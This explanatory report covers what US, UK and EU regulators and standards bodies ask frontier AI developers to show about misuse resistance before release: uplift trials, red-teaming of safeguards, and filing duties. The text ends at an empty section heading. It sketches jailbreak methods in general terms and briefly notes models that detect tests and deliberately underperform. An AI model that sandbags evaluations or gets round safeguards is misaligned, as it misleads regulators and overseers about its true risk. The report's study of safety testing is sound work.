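# What regulators ask frontier AI developers to show about malicious use before release

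## What does resistance to malicious use mean?

A frontier AI model is one of the most capable general-purpose models of its day. Malicious use, or misuse, means that a person deliberately uses such a model to cause harm, for instance to build a weapon or break into a computer network. The term excludes accidents and cases in which a model acts against its own users. A model resists malicious use to the extent that people who attempt it gain little from the model. Since 2023, governments have asked developers for evidence of this resistance before they release a model. Some governments require the evidence by law and others ask for it voluntarily, and they differ considerably over what evidence they would accept.

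### Three claims a developer can make

Suppose a person with no laboratory training asks a model for help producing a dangerous pathogen. The developer can offer a regulator three reassurances. It can say that the model is unable to give this person serious help. It can say that the model could help, but that safeguards (measures against misuse, such as trained refusals, filters on inputs and outputs, or account monitoring) stop it. Or it can say that the model gives such help only to people who have passed a check, which this person would fail.

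Each of these needs its own kind of evidence. Google DeepMind's *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (2025) treats them all as building blocks for a safety case, a structured, evidence-based argument that a system is safe for a given use in a given setting.

*Safety Cases* (Clymer et al., 2024) describes the standard argument for inability. A red team, meaning people who play the attacker, works out how someone could cause the harm with an unrestricted model. The team then designs proxy tasks so that a model that fails them could not carry out those plans. Finally, the developer has to argue that the red team is about as good at inventing attacks as real attackers. The paper concedes that this last step is hard to justify, because no team will think of everything.

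Testers have to rely on proxies because it would be unethical to give a novice a model and wait to see whether they produce a pathogen. Bengio, Clare and colleagues (2026) note in *International AI Safety Report 2026* that even a careful study may breach weapons treaties or national security law. Testers therefore run capability evaluations, which measure what a model can do on tasks that resemble the real one when testers try to get the most out of it. They set multiple-choice questions, have experts mark longer answers, or let the model attempt a multi-step task by itself. The most direct method is an uplift trial, in which people with the model and people without it attempt the same harmless task.

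A low score is informative only if the testers tried hard to get a high one. Elicitation means drawing out a model's full ability with better prompts, tools, more computing time or fine-tuning (further training of a finished model). The DeepMind paper cites researchers who raised scores on a hacking benchmark by up to 20 times, largely by letting the model use tools and reason step by step. Further effort can always draw out a little more ability, and the paper leaves open how much effort is enough.

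The choice of proxy matters at least as much, as two trials published in February 2026 show. In *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks*, Zhang, Knight and colleagues (2026) gave novices biology problems to solve at a computer, allowing up to 13 hours for some of them. Novices with access to AI models were 4.16 times as accurate as those with only the internet. On three of the four tests with expert scores, the assisted novices beat the experts. The models alone often outperformed the assisted novices, so the novices were not using the models' full capabilities.

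*Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong, Kleinman and colleagues, 2026) tested 153 novices in a physical laboratory for eight weeks, on tasks that together served as a proxy for producing a virus. Half had the leading models of mid-2025 with the safety filters off, and half had only the internet. In the AI group, 5.2% completed the core sequence of tasks, compared with 6.6% in the internet-only group. Participants in both groups rated YouTube as more helpful than any single AI model.

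A developer could cite the laboratory trial, the more realistic of the two, as evidence of inability. But its finding of "no significant difference" does not establish that a model cannot give serious help. Only nine people finished the sequence, far too few to detect a moderate effect. When Hong and colleagues pooled the data across tasks, they estimated that AI access made success on a typical task about 1.4 times as likely, with a plausible range from 0.74 (a slight hindrance) to 2.62 (more than a doubling). The group with AI also got further through the intermediate steps. The models tested are now well over a year old.

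Developers have become less willing to argue that their models are safe because they lack dangerous capabilities. In 2025 OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind each released models with extra safeguards against biological misuse. Bengio and colleagues report that Anthropic had no definitive evidence that Claude Opus 4 had crossed the company's danger threshold, but added the protections because it could not rule this out. The argument for safety then depends on the safeguards, which makes them "load bearing", in the phrase of *An Example Safety Case for Safeguards Against Misuse* (2025).

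The evidence then has to be about the safeguards, and it comes mainly from red-teaming, in which people or programs try to get past the model's defences. An input that succeeds is called a jailbreak. In the pathogen case, a red-teamer might pose as a legitimate researcher or hide the question inside an innocent-looking puzzle. Developers use capability evaluations to find out whether safeguards are necessary, and red-teaming to find out whether they are sufficient. The two are easy to confuse because a model may refuse every question in a capability test, which doesn't show whether it knows the answers.

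In red-teaming, one good jailbreak refutes the claim that a model resists misuse, while a month without one shows only that this team did not find any in the time it had. Robustness has been hard to achieve elsewhere in machine learning. According to the DeepMind paper, researchers have written more than 9,000 papers on making image classifiers robust to hostile inputs, yet an attacker with full access to a classifier can still fool it easily. The developer therefore has to estimate residual risk, the risk that remains once the safeguards are in place. In the computer-based trial by Zhang and colleagues, 89.6% of participants reported little difficulty in getting sensitive information despite the safeguards. That figure is concerning, but it is weak evidence about the stronger protections because it was self-reported and only 11% of participants used Claude Opus 4.

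If the developer relies on restricted access, much of the evidence concerns people and procedures. The regulator would want to know how the developer checks identity, whether it asks for a stated purpose, and whether it notices when a vetted account changes hands or is used in unusual ways. The DeepMind paper uses as examples banks, which must know their customers, and DNA synthesis companies, which screen orders. The model must also be hard to steal. If the general public gets a weaker version, the developer must still argue either that this version is unable to help with malicious use or that safeguards prevent it from doing so.

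A developer that releases an open-weight model publishes its parameters, or weights, so anyone can download, run and alter it. Users can fine-tune the model to stop refusing requests, and no one monitors their use or checks who they are. Of the three claims, the developer can therefore rely only on inability, and that claim has to remain true after other people train the model further.

"Serious help" also needs a baseline. Much of what the novice wants to know is already in libraries and on the internet, so most evaluators assess marginal risk, the risk that a model adds beyond what existing models and tools already make possible. Both trials gave the comparison group internet access for this reason. But the baseline rises as models improve. If last year's models already help a little, this year's can add only a little more and still leave the novice much better off than before any models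 existed.

### Which harms, and why before release

Regulators ask about only some kinds of misuse. The Center for Strategic and International Studies (CSIS), a Washington think tank, compared nine frontier AI frameworks in *Toward a Federal Framework*. It found that all the US state bills it examined cover cyber-attacks and chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear (CBRN) weapons. The European Union also covers wider harms, such as large-scale manipulation. The US bills' thresholds for a "catastrophic" event are 50 to 100 deaths and $1 billion in damage.

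These misuses are selected for their severity, not for how well they are documented. Bengio and colleagues describe AI-assisted scams, blackmail and fake intimate images as well documented, but these mostly fall below such thresholds. People can learn from many cases of fraud and adjust, but waiting to learn from attacks with engineered pathogens would risk severe harm, so the evidence has to come from tests.

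Cyber-attacks are a slightly different case because there are known incidents. AI companies report that criminals and state-linked groups use their models. But the skill of finding software flaws is useful both for repairing them and for exploiting them, so a model that could not help attackers at all would be of little use to defenders.

Regulators also have practical reasons to ask before release. The UK government's *Emerging processes for frontier AI safety* (2023) observed that developers often discover what a model can do only after millions of people have used it. A company can withdraw a model that it runs on its own servers, but people may already have used it to cause harm, and the company cannot recall published weights. An elicitation method discovered after release may also give every user an ability that nobody tested for.

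Policymakers who act on early evidence may entrench measures that do not work, but waiting for conclusive data may leave the public exposed. Bengio and colleagues call this the "evidence dilemma". Testing before release has also become less reliable, because models now more often distinguish a test from real use.

### How the requests began

Leading developers made the first promises in July 2023, in a set of voluntary commitments to the White House that included testing their models before release. The UK government published a paper that October, days before it hosted the AI Safety Summit at Bletchley Park. The paper described nine processes, six of which companies had committed to in July, but required none of them. It already contained much of the vocabulary used later. It described companies setting risk thresholds in advance, reassessing residual risk after adding safeguards, and giving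 outside testers a version of the model without safeguards and the means to fine-tune it. At the summit, governments discussed external evaluation of frontier systems before deployment.

On 30 October 2023 President Biden signed Executive Order 14110, which made part of this a legal duty. It relied on the Defense Production Act, which gives the president powers over industry for national defence. The order's text in the Federal Register (2023) defines a "dual-use foundation model" as a large, broadly capable model that performs well, or that someone could easily modify to perform well, at tasks that pose a serious risk to security. Its examples include making it substantially easier for non-experts to acquire CBRN weapons, and automating the discovery and exploitation of software flaws. A model met the definition even if it reached users with safeguards in place, so the duty to report depended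 on the model's ability, and safeguards were a separate matter.

Developers of such models had to give the government their red-team results and describe what they had done to improve those results. The National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) was to write guidance on the tests, which led to its document AI 800-1. Until that guidance was written, the reports had to cover biological weapons and software exploits, among other things. An interim rule applied this duty to models trained with more than 10^26 arithmetic operations, or 10^23 for models trained mainly on biological sequence data. CIO Dive reported a senior official as saying that the 10^26 threshold would probably not cover any system then on the market.

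When the duty took effect in January 2024, the White House adviser Ben Buchanan told the Associated Press that the government wanted "to know AI systems are safe before they're released to the public". Companies did not yet have to follow any common standard for the tests, according to *AI companies to start safety test reports under Defense Production Act* (Boak, 2024). The order's wording also fell short of Buchanan's aim, because it only required companies to report, so a company that reported alarming results had complied.

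The order lasted about a year, until President Trump rescinded it on 20 January 2025, his first day back in office, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Controlling Advanced Artificial Intelligence* (2026). Voluntary agreements also provided for testing before release. Anthropic and OpenAI had such agreements with the government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation, and CSIS reports that Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI signed theirs in 2026. In June 2026, Trump's Executive Order 14409 added a voluntary scheme under which developers give the government early access to their models.

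At a summit in Seoul on 21 May 2024, 16 companies, including Amazon, OpenAI and China's Zhipu.ai, agreed to the Frontier AI Safety Commitments. CSIS puts the eventual number of signatories at 20. AGORA's *Frontier AI Safety Commitments, AI Seoul Summit 2024* (2024) reproduces the text, which commits each company to assess its models before deployment and to set thresholds at which severe risks would be intolerable. A company may deploy a model only if it judges that the risk remaining after mitigation is below those thresholds. Each company also had to publish a safety framework explaining how it would do this.

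On paper, that commitment is stricter than Executive Order 14110, which never required developers to withhold a model. But the company sets the threshold, runs the assessment and judges the result, though governments may offer input. At the same summit, 27 nations agreed to develop shared thresholds, including for biological and chemical weapons, which would have partly solved this problem. Instead, the laws that followed mostly adopted the companies' own practices. CSIS found that the more demanding state bills failed, while modest ones that mirrored what the industry already did were enacted.

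### Four forms of request

A request for evidence can take four forms, and a single law may combine several of them.

- **Publish.** The developer makes its safety framework or its test results public, as the Seoul signatories promised to do. Anyone can check the company against its own words, but it may leave out sensitive details, and in this field those are often the ones that matter.
- **File.** The developer sends a report to an authority, which can see more than the public does. Executive Order 14110 worked this way, and so does the European Union's Code of Practice. A filing is worth as much as the authority's ability to read it critically and its power to respond.
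- **Submit to testing.** Outsiders, often from a government institute, examine the model themselves. They no longer have to take the developer's elicitation on trust, though they still depend on the developer for time and for access to a version without safeguards.
- **Pass a set mark.** The model must meet a standard that someone other than the developer has fixed, or it does not go on release. Neither the 2023 order nor the Seoul commitments went this far. To set such a mark, a regulator has to decide how much help to the novice is too much, and then find a test that can measure it.

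## What evidence do standards bodies ask for?

Executive Order 14110 directed NIST to write guidance on testing. NIST is part of the US Department of Commerce and has no power to regulate AI companies. Its US AI Safety Institute published a first draft of the guidance in July 2024 and a longer one, *Managing Misuse Risk for Dual-Use Foundation Models*, in January 2025. The second draft is usually called AI 800-1. Following it is voluntary, and NIST seems never to have finished it, but it lists in detail what a developer would write down to persuade an outsider that people cannot easily misuse its model.

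### The list in AI 800-1

NIST's draft has seven objectives, from identifying risks before training to publishing reports after release. Each objective has practices, and each practice has recommendations and a list of "documentation", meaning records that could show whether the developer followed the practice and whether it worked. A developer may use a different method if it keeps similar records and explains why its method is at least as good. It may also restrict sensitive records to national security authorities.

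The records that bear most directly on the release decision are these:

| Practice | What the developer writes down |
|---|---|
| 1.1 Comparison with deployed models | Which models it used for comparison, and how it expects the new one to differ |
| 1.2 Threat profiles | The list of profiles, why the list is adequate, and how it will be updated |
| 1.3 Risk assessment | An assessment for each profile, and how past predictions compared with events |
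| 4.1 Capability tests | Tasks, results, sample data, a method others could reproduce, and what the tasks reveal about the risk |
| 4.2 Red-teaming of safeguards | The goal, the team, its time, resources and access, and a summary of results |
| 5.1 Safeguards | Which safeguards are in place, and the evidence that they work |
| 5.2 Residual risk | The level of access and the assessed risk for each form of release |
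| 5.3 Release decision | The grounds for judging that the risk was adequately managed |

A threat profile names a possible attacker, the chain of tasks that leads to the harm, the tasks the model would help with, and the harm itself. One ability may need several profiles, since a criminal organisation and a foreign state would use automated discovery of software flaws in different ways. Writing out the whole chain makes it easier to judge how much the model contributes. An attacker with perfect laboratory instructions from a model would still need a laboratory, and NIST observes that controls on physical materials may affect the real risk more than the model does.

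NIST calls the deployed models used for comparison "proxy models" (unrelated to proxy tasks). The developer looks at released models of similar ability and collects what is known about how often people misuse them, how useful they are for harmful work and how well their safeguards have held. This is the only evidence on the list that comes from real misuse. It is weakest for a model well ahead of everything already released, which is the case that worries regulators most. NIST therefore says the developer should state how uncertain its forecast is, and test more often during training if the forecast is very uncertain.

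A developer's record of past predictions is easy to overlook. A developer that said last year's model would be of little use to criminals can check whether it was right. After a few years of such checks, a regulator would know much better how far to trust the company's other estimates.

NIST suggests starting capability testing with inexpensive automated benchmarks. If the results indicate that the model lacks a dangerous ability, the developer may not need to test further. If the results are inconclusive or worrying, the developer should move to slower, more precise tests. NIST warns that such a benchmark can indicate a danger that a realistic test does not confirm. The two biology trials of February 2026 fit that pattern, at least on the surface.

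Evaluators should also elicit as much of the model's ability as they can. If a real attacker could put in more effort than they did, evaluators should allow for the gap when interpreting the result. NIST does not explain how to work out that allowance.

### How to test the safeguards

Practice 4.2, on red-teaming, is the part of the draft that deals most directly with resistance to malicious use. For example, a developer that wants to show that a criminal gang could not use its hosted model to break into a hospital's network might hire six security specialists for three weeks.

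The specialists cannot attack a hospital, so they need a proxy task, such as breaking into a replica of its network. NIST recommends that a proxy be at least as easy as causing the real harm. If the team fails at an easier task, it would probably fail at the real attack too, but failing at a harder one wouldn't show whether it could carry out the attack. The model's safeguards also affect the difficulty. If its filters react more strongly to the replica than they would to a real target, the test will be harder than the real attack and will make the model look safer than it is.

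NIST's criterion for choosing testers is their ability to succeed, which includes expertise in the field, independence from the developer and a mix of perspectives. Testers should have no incentive that conflicts with the goal, and employees who want the launch to go ahead on time have such an incentive. Testers also need a clear task, a measure of success and some reward for achieving it. The developer should also consider waiving its terms of service and any legal liability for the testers, who could otherwise lose their accounts for doing the tests.

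The developer then compares the team with the gang. The team's six people may be more skilled, but they have three weeks and the gang may have a year. NIST suggests making up the difference by giving the team more resources or an easier task. For example, the developer might give the team deeper access to the model, or split a long attack into parts that the team can attempt separately. The team should know at least as much about the model as an attacker would, and the developer should disclose anything about the safeguards that it withheld from the team.

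Letting the red team read the filter's instructions is a sensible way to make up for having less time than a real attacker, but nobody knows how many months of a gang's time that access is worth. NIST doesn't say, and it acknowledges elsewhere in the draft that organisations may be unable to simulate a real attacker's time, resources and niche expertise. The comparison therefore depends on the developer's judgement.

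NIST also wants the team to find the lowest level of access at which it succeeds, from ordinary use through the developer's interface up to direct possession of the model's code and parameters. If the team succeeds only when it has the parameters, the result may support releasing the model on the company's own servers but not publishing the parameters. NIST suggests testing the model without its safeguards too. If the team fails even then, the model may lack the ability, in which case the test doesn't show whether the safeguards work.

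Finally, the developer should think about what happens once a method of attack becomes public. A jailbreak matters less if the developer is likely to hear of it first and can fix it quickly.

After each exercise, the developer records which risks it was meant to address, its goal, who was on the team and what they knew, and how much time, access and other resources they had. The developer also writes a "high-level summary" of the results, including how far the team got and how its members interpret the outcome. Their interpretation is useful because the specialists can report if they were close to the goal when time ran out.

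Even so, this record is thinner than the one for capability tests, which must be detailed enough for someone else to repeat the test. The list for Practice 4.2 does not mention the attacks the team tried, the ones that worked, or the comparison with a real attacker, even though the recommendations emphasize that comparison. A regulator would have to reconstruct it from the red-team record and the threat profile. Developers have a good reason to leave working jailbreaks out of a public report, but that reason is much weaker for a confidential filing.

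### From test results to release

Practices 5.1 to 5.3 cover how developers use these results to decide whether to release a model. Under Practice 5.1, developers choose safeguards in proportion to the risk. NIST tells them to "establish evidence of safeguards' effectiveness before relying on them", whereas many of its other recommendations only ask developers to "consider" a step. The evidence can come from red-teaming or from how well similar safeguards have performed on models already in use.

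Under Practice 5.2, the developer estimates the residual risk separately for each planned form of release. The same model might be available through a chat website, a service that lets customers fine-tune it, and a download, which differ in how many people can reach the model and how much they can change it. If the developer adds a safeguard in response to a bad test result, it should consider repeating the red-teaming, because the earlier results came from a system it no longer plans to release.

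Under Practice 5.3, a developer that still cannot manage the risk adequately should decide whether to modify or delay the release. It could add safeguards, take more time to improve its risk estimate, or offer the model to fewer people. NIST also suggests a "margin of safety", a buffer between the estimated risk and the risk expected in the real world. After release, attackers keep learning how to get around the safeguards and extend the model with other tools, so a test can only measure the risk at the time it is run. The buffer should be larger for harms that are more severe or less certain, but NIST does not say how large.

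The developer then writes down why it judged the risk acceptable, including that the risk fell within "the organization's risk tolerances". As with the Seoul commitments, the company sets its own limit, so a developer with a high tolerance could follow every practice and still release a dangerous model. NIST notes that a company's tolerances may reflect its legal obligations, so a law could set the limit that the draft doesn't.

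NIST's list of challenges includes a more basic difficulty: safeguards are "often underdeveloped and brittle", and few techniques exist to judge whether they are adequate under real conditions. Models trained to refuse harmful requests will often comply if someone rephrases the request or adds text to it. NIST adds in a footnote that some objectives may be hard to achieve fully given the current state of the science, so the practices may only bring a developer closer to them.

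This is hard to reconcile with Practice 5.1. If safeguards often break and the tests of them are immature, a strict reader could conclude that no developer should yet rely on safeguards against the most severe harms, while a lenient reader could conclude that running the best available test is enough. The draft doesn't settle which reading is right. The margin of safety could in principle reconcile the two readings, but only if somebody decides how big it should be.

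### The British principles

In its 2025 *Principles for safeguard evaluation*, the UK's testing body, the AI Security Institute, sets out a five-step process for developers to show that the safeguards they rely on are effective.

The developer first turns its policies into requirements for its safeguards. For example, if its terms of use forbid customers to carry out cyber-attacks with the model, the safeguards must prevent them from doing so. It helps if the developer also states which attackers it has in mind and what it assumes about them.

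In the second step the developer lists its safeguards, which the institute sorts by what they do. System safeguards stop someone who has access to the model from getting harmful behaviour out of it. Access safeguards keep people who would misuse the system from using it at all. Maintenance safeguards keep the other two working, and are probably the easiest for a developer to forget.

The developer then gathers evidence. Besides red-teaming, this can include testing the safeguards on existing sets of prompts or using other AI systems to attack them automatically. The institute considers it important that outsiders either collect some of this evidence or assess the developer's. The fourth step is a plan for regular reassessment, because new jailbreaks keep appearing. Last, the developer combines the evidence and the plan into a justification that the safeguards meet the requirements and will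 continue to meet them. The institute would like developers to show this justification to relevant third parties for criticism and to publish it, with redactions if necessary.

The full paper, *Principles for evaluating misuse safeguards of frontier AI systems*, includes a template of questions for the developer to answer. The template is meant to standardise how developers test safeguards and present the results, so that outside evaluators do not have to work out a new format for each company.

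The British and American documents agree on a good deal, and both leave the final judgement to the developer. The American draft is broader, also covering whether the model is dangerous in the first place and how to stop people from stealing it, which the AI Security Institute explicitly leaves out. The British principles would be of little use to a developer that claims its model is unable to help with a weapon.

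The British process adds a claim that a test can refute. Under AI 800-1, the developer estimates how much risk remains and then decides whether to accept it. Under the British principles, the developer first states what its safeguards must prevent, and a red team can then try to show that they don't prevent it. Taken literally, a requirement that no user can ever get help with a cyber-attack would fail at the first good jailbreak. Much therefore depends on how the requirement describes the attacker. Stopping a novice with a free afternoon is much easier than stopping a skilled team with a month, so a developer that can choose between them has a lot of control over how strict the requirement is.

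They also differ in how they account for changes over time. NIST puts monitoring under a separate objective and suggests a buffer at release. The institute makes the retesting plan part of the case for release. Retesting is most useful to a developer that can still fix its safeguards, and a developer that has published the model's weights mostly cannot fix them.

Neither approach specifies how good a developer's result has to be. The AI Security Institute later took up that problem in *Making safeguard evaluations actionable*, which introduces an example of a safety case.

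### What commenters wanted

NIST's *Updated Guidelines for Managing Misuse Risk for Dual-Use Foundation Models*, which announced the second American draft, reports that more than 70 experts from industry, universities and civil society commented on the first. Several wanted the tests to look more like real misuse. The Center for Democracy and Technology (CDT, 2024) asked for subject-matter experts on red teams, for red-teamers to learn the common ways around safeguards, and for tests in realistic settings. It also wanted developers to tell businesses that build on their models how uncertain the results are, since a safeguard that works in the developer's own product may not work in someone else's.

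The Institute for AI Policy and Strategy's *Response to the RFC on U.S. Artificial Intelligence Safety Institute's AI-800-1 Draft* also argued that what a model can do depends partly on the tools it has access to, so testers should measure its abilities both with and without them. The second draft partly meets these requests. It recommends domain experts and a realistic setting for red-teaming, and it suggests testing the model both alone and as part of a larger product.

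Industry groups responded more favorably than one might expect. Abbate and Lekas, writing for the Software & Information Industry Association, called the first draft "an important first step" and praised it for acknowledging how immature the methods were. The AI Alliance, a group of companies and research institutions that promotes open AI development, says that NIST adopted many of its recommendations. The Center for Data Innovation's *Comments to AISI on Managing Misuse Risk for Dual-Use Foundation Models* (2024) asked for a way to report incidents and for attention to misuse that spreads through networks of AI agents. The second draft includes a practice on reporting incidents but none on networks of agents. That omission seems more serious now that companies run large teams of agents.

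NIST says the main changes were new appendices on evaluation methods, on chemical and biological misuse, and on cyber misuse, and more advice for other companies in the supply chain and for developers of open models. NIST also put more emphasis on marginal risk, so the problem of a rising baseline affects its guidelines too.

### An unfinished draft

NIST released the second draft of AI 800-1 on 15 January 2025. Five days later, President Trump rescinded the executive order that had called for it, but NIST continued collecting comments until 15 March. Digital Policy Alert's tracker entry, *National Institute of Standards and Technology updated guidelines on managing misuse risk*, still gave the status as "processing consultation" in December 2025. NIST's list of recent AI publications in late 2026 does not include a final version. A company that says it follows AI 800-1 is therefore following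 a draft that is almost two years old.

The institute that wrote it has since changed its name twice, first to the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) and then to NIST's *Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI)*. The latest change follows a wider one in government vocabulary. *What AI’s rebrand to ‘super intelligence’ means for the Pentagon* (Terrill, 2026) reports that the federal government has adopted "super intelligence" in place of "artificial intelligence", though some experts find the new term more aspirational than accurate. The center still helps industry develop voluntary standards and has testing agreements with developers. Its evaluations are to focus on "demonstrable risks", such as cyber-attacks and biological and chemical weapons.

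NIST has kept publishing, but on smaller questions. *Towards Best Practices for Automated Benchmark Evaluations* introduced NIST's draft AI 800-2, which was open for comment until March 2026. AI 800-3 covers the statistics of test results, and AI 800-4 covers practices after deployment. In August, NIST released a draft framework for testing AI systems in different fields, *The TEVV-Athlon Framework for Evaluating AI Systems* (2026). In November, NIST (2026) issued a draft set of shared terms for attacks on AI systems and the defences against them.

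NIST's *Towards Best Practices for Evaluating SI-Driven Uplift* (2026) is the newest draft and the closest to the subject of malicious use. The draft (SP 2400-801) opened for comment on 24 November, and comments close on 22 February 2027. The two biology trials tried to measure uplift and reached such different results that common methods would be welcome.

These documents mostly explain how to measure things well. AI 800-1 tried to go further and set out in full what a developer should be able to show before it releases a model. Better measurements would make such an account more credible but cannot replace it, because someone still has to decide which results would justify a release.

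In June 2026, the Centre for the Governance of AI (GovAI), a British research group, published *Towards a Common Standard for Evaluating Frontier AI Safeguards Against Biological Misuse*, which says there is still "no agreed way to judge" whether safeguards work or how they compare from one model to the next. GovAI wants companies to test against shared benchmarks and report how easily people can bypass the safeguards, how capable the model is once they do, and how often the safeguards block harmless requests. Without that last figure, a developer could get an excellent score with a filter that refuses nearly everything to do with biology, making the model useless to biologists.

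GovAI also recommends that companies assess the safeguards for each major form of release, not just once per model. NIST had suggested much the same in January 2025, and GovAI's need to ask again suggests that voluntary guidance had not made it normal practice. The longer-term proposal, so far only a sketch, is a scale of "safeguard levels" that would combine results from all the defences around a model and indicate which attackers they can withstand. In October 2026 the AI Security Institute set out the technical practices it considers most urgent, which it intends to develop with industry and others.

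### Formal standards

NIST's drafts and the British principles are guidance from government bodies. Formal standards come from organisations in which national delegations agree on a text, and they tend to carry more weight because contracts and laws can refer to them. So far, they provide less detail than the guidance on testing for malicious use. A 2026 NIST report on how to judge whether AI standards achieve their goals still lists testing methods and metrics among the areas that urgently need standards.

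The International Organization for Standardization and the International Electrotechnical Commission published ISO/IEC 42001, the best-known international standard for AI, in 2023. It covers how an organisation manages its AI work, including who is responsible for what and how the organisation assesses risks and audits itself. A company can be certified under it without showing that any particular model withstood red-team testing.

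The European standards bodies CEN and CENELEC write standards that companies can use to show they comply with EU law. The European Commission's 2023 request for standards to support the AI Act covered high-risk systems, such as software that sorts job applications, but not general-purpose models. For the most capable models, the EU used a Code of Practice instead.

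## What must be filed in the European Union before release?

The EU's AI Act is binding on any company that offers a general-purpose AI model in the EU, wherever the company has its headquarters. Article 55, reproduced in the Future of Life Institute's *Obligations of providers of general-purpose AI models with systemic risk*, covers the most capable of these models, which the Act calls general-purpose AI models "with systemic risk". Each provider (normally the developer) must evaluate the model with state-of-the-art methods, including documented adversarial testing, and must assess and reduce systemic risks. It must also keep the model and its infrastructure secure and report serious incidents to the AI Office, the part of the European Commission that supervises these models.

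Article 55 sets no pass mark and doesn't specify when testing must happen. The timing comes from Recital 114 in the Act's preamble, which calls for evaluating a model "in particular prior to its first placing on the market" (text from the law firm Mishcon de Reya's *Recital 114*).

The Act defines a systemic risk as one that is specific to capabilities matching or exceeding those of the most advanced models and that has a significant impact on the EU market. According to the European Commission, the Act presumes a model has such capabilities if its training took more than 10^25 FLOP (arithmetic operations). President Biden's 2023 order used a threshold ten times as high.

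A developer can use the Code of Practice, which the Commission published in July 2025, to show that it complies with Article 55. The Code is voluntary and adds no legal duties. A developer that signs it promises to follow detailed measures, and the Commission then focuses on checking whether the developer does so. Only the safety and security chapter deals with systemic risk.

The chairs who drafted that chapter were worried about its scope when it came out. In a statement that opens the Future of Life Institute's *Safety & Security Chapter*, they say they wrote it for about 5 to 15 companies. They cite estimates that hundreds of models will pass 10^25 FLOP within a few years, most of them well behind the frontier. The chairs wanted the Commission to raise the threshold, add criteria based on capability, or let developers quickly contest the presumption. A year later, in July 2026, the Commission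 still gave the threshold as 10^25 FLOP.

### One model's route to market

Imagine a developer that has signed the Code and plans to release a chat model, hosted on its own servers, on 7 June 2027. By late January it knows that training will exceed 10^25 FLOP. Its calendar might look like this:

| Date in 2027 | Step |
|---|---|
| 1 February | The developer notifies the Commission |
| 1 March | Last day to confirm its Safety and Security Framework |
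| 8 March | Last day to give the AI Office an unredacted copy |
| March to May | Full risk assessment, including tests by outsiders |
| 7 June | Release, and the deadline for the Model Report |
| 28 June | Last day for the full Report if the developer filed an interim one |
| 7 December | First six-monthly update |

The developer must confirm its Framework within four weeks of notifying the Commission and at least two weeks before release. If it notifies early, as here, the four-week deadline comes first, but for a developer that notifies late, the two-week deadline may come first. After confirming the Framework, the developer has five business days to send it to the AI Office, which might therefore receive it only a week before release.

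The Framework describes how the company manages risk across all its models, much like the safety frameworks that companies promised at Seoul. It covers when the company runs quick tests during training, which levels of capability it considers dangerous, what safeguards each level requires, and whether any government influences its release decisions. The company must also forecast when it will have a model that exceeds the highest risk level its models have reached, and explain its assumptions. The AI Office can later compare these forecasts with what happened, as NIST wanted developers to do with their own past predictions.

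The developer then identifies the risks, including four that the Code requires every signatory to assess: CBRN weapons, cyber-attacks, harmful manipulation of large populations or important decision-makers, and loss of human control over the model. The first three are mainly about malicious use. The risks from CBRN weapons and cyber-attacks include the model making it significantly easier for malicious actors to get started. For each risk, the developer writes scenarios, such as a novice trying to produce a pathogen or a gang breaking into a hospital's network.

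For each of the four risks, the developer must also define measurable tiers based on what the model can do, including at least one higher tier that the model has not yet reached. For biology, our developer might put a model in the second tier if it makes novices noticeably more successful at a proxy task for producing a virus.

The developer chooses the tiers and the tests, and these choices can decide which tier a model is placed in. Judging by the two biology trials of February 2026, a developer that measured novices' answers at a computer would probably have put 2025 models in a high tier, while one that counted completed laboratory work might have put them in a low one. Both measures would satisfy the requirement that tiers be measurable, but the developer must justify its choice to the AI Office.

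### How hard the testers must try

Under the Code, a signatory must be at least as good at drawing out the model's capabilities as the people who would misuse it in the signatory's own scenarios. If the gang in the hospital scenario could fine-tune the model and connect it to hacking tools, the testers have to do the same. They must also test the model as customers will probably use it, including with any tools it will have, and reduce the risk that the model deliberately underperforms because it detects a test.

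This is stricter than AI 800-1, which lets testers fall short of a real attacker and then adjust for the difference. But a developer can still make the test easier by describing weak attackers, as with the British principles.

Under the chapter, testing teams need technical skill and knowledge of the field, such as a relevant PhD or three years' work on the risk in question. They should have the version of the model with the fewest safeguards, and enough computing power for long and repeated runs. At least 20 business days is appropriate for most evaluations. The developer also has to provide engineering support, partly to catch software faults or refusals that lower the model's scores.

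Outsiders must also test the model. They must have no financial, operational or management dependence on the developer, and the developer may not store or analyse their test runs without permission. The developer can go without outside testers if the model is similar to an earlier one that it has grounds to consider safe. It can also do so if it searches early, for instance with a public call open for 20 business days, and still finds nobody qualified. In that case, it must count the lack of outside testers as an extra source of uncertainty when it decides whether the risk is acceptable.

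The second exception is reasonable while few organisations can do this work, but developers could come to use it routinely. The AI Office can at least see when a developer relies on it, because the developer must justify the missing evaluation in its Model Report.

### When are safeguards robust enough?

If tests show that our model, without safeguards, gives novices serious help with biology, the case for release depends on refusals, filters and account monitoring. Measure 5.1 is then the most important requirement. It requires signatories to use safeguards that are "sufficiently robust under adversarial pressure", and gives jailbreaks and fine-tuning attacks as examples. Signatories must also take into account how they will release the model. A developer that lets customers fine-tune a hosted model has to consider attacks that aren't possible through a plain chat website, and publishing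 the weights raises further problems.

Under Appendix 3, the more the decision relies on safeguards, the more thoroughly the developer must test them. If the model can barely write working malware, the developer needs little evidence about its cyber filters. If biology filters are the only thing preventing a novice from misusing a capable model, the developer must test them broadly and in depth. It must consider whether the safeguards work as planned, whether people can get around them or already have, and how likely they are to become less effective.

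"Sufficiently robust" safeguards are meant to keep the risk acceptable, and the developer decides what is acceptable using the criteria in its own Framework. The Seoul commitments and AI 800-1 take a similar approach.

The Code limits the developer's freedom in two ways. First, the developer must explain to the AI Office in writing why its criteria ensure that the risk is acceptable. Second, the Code often requires "state of the art" methods, which it defines as going beyond the best practice that companies already accept. The AI Office also receives reports from several competitors. If their filters withstand skilled attackers for weeks and the developer's filter fails on the first afternoon, the developer will struggle to defend it as sufficiently robust.

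A comparison with competitors is less useful if everyone's safeguards are weak. As written, the Code treats state-of-the-art methods as only a minimum, so a developer whose best safeguards still leave an unacceptable risk must withhold the model. AI 800-1 left this point open. A company a week from launch might not read the Code so strictly.

The chapter is more specific about theft. It requires developers to plan for attackers from outside the company, including a group roughly comparable to ten experienced professionals working for several months with up to €1 million. The chapter doesn't give a similar description of the people who try to jailbreak the model. That would have been very useful, because a red team can test a claim about ten people working for several months, but "adversarial pressure" is too vague to test.

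### Who decides, and what goes in the file

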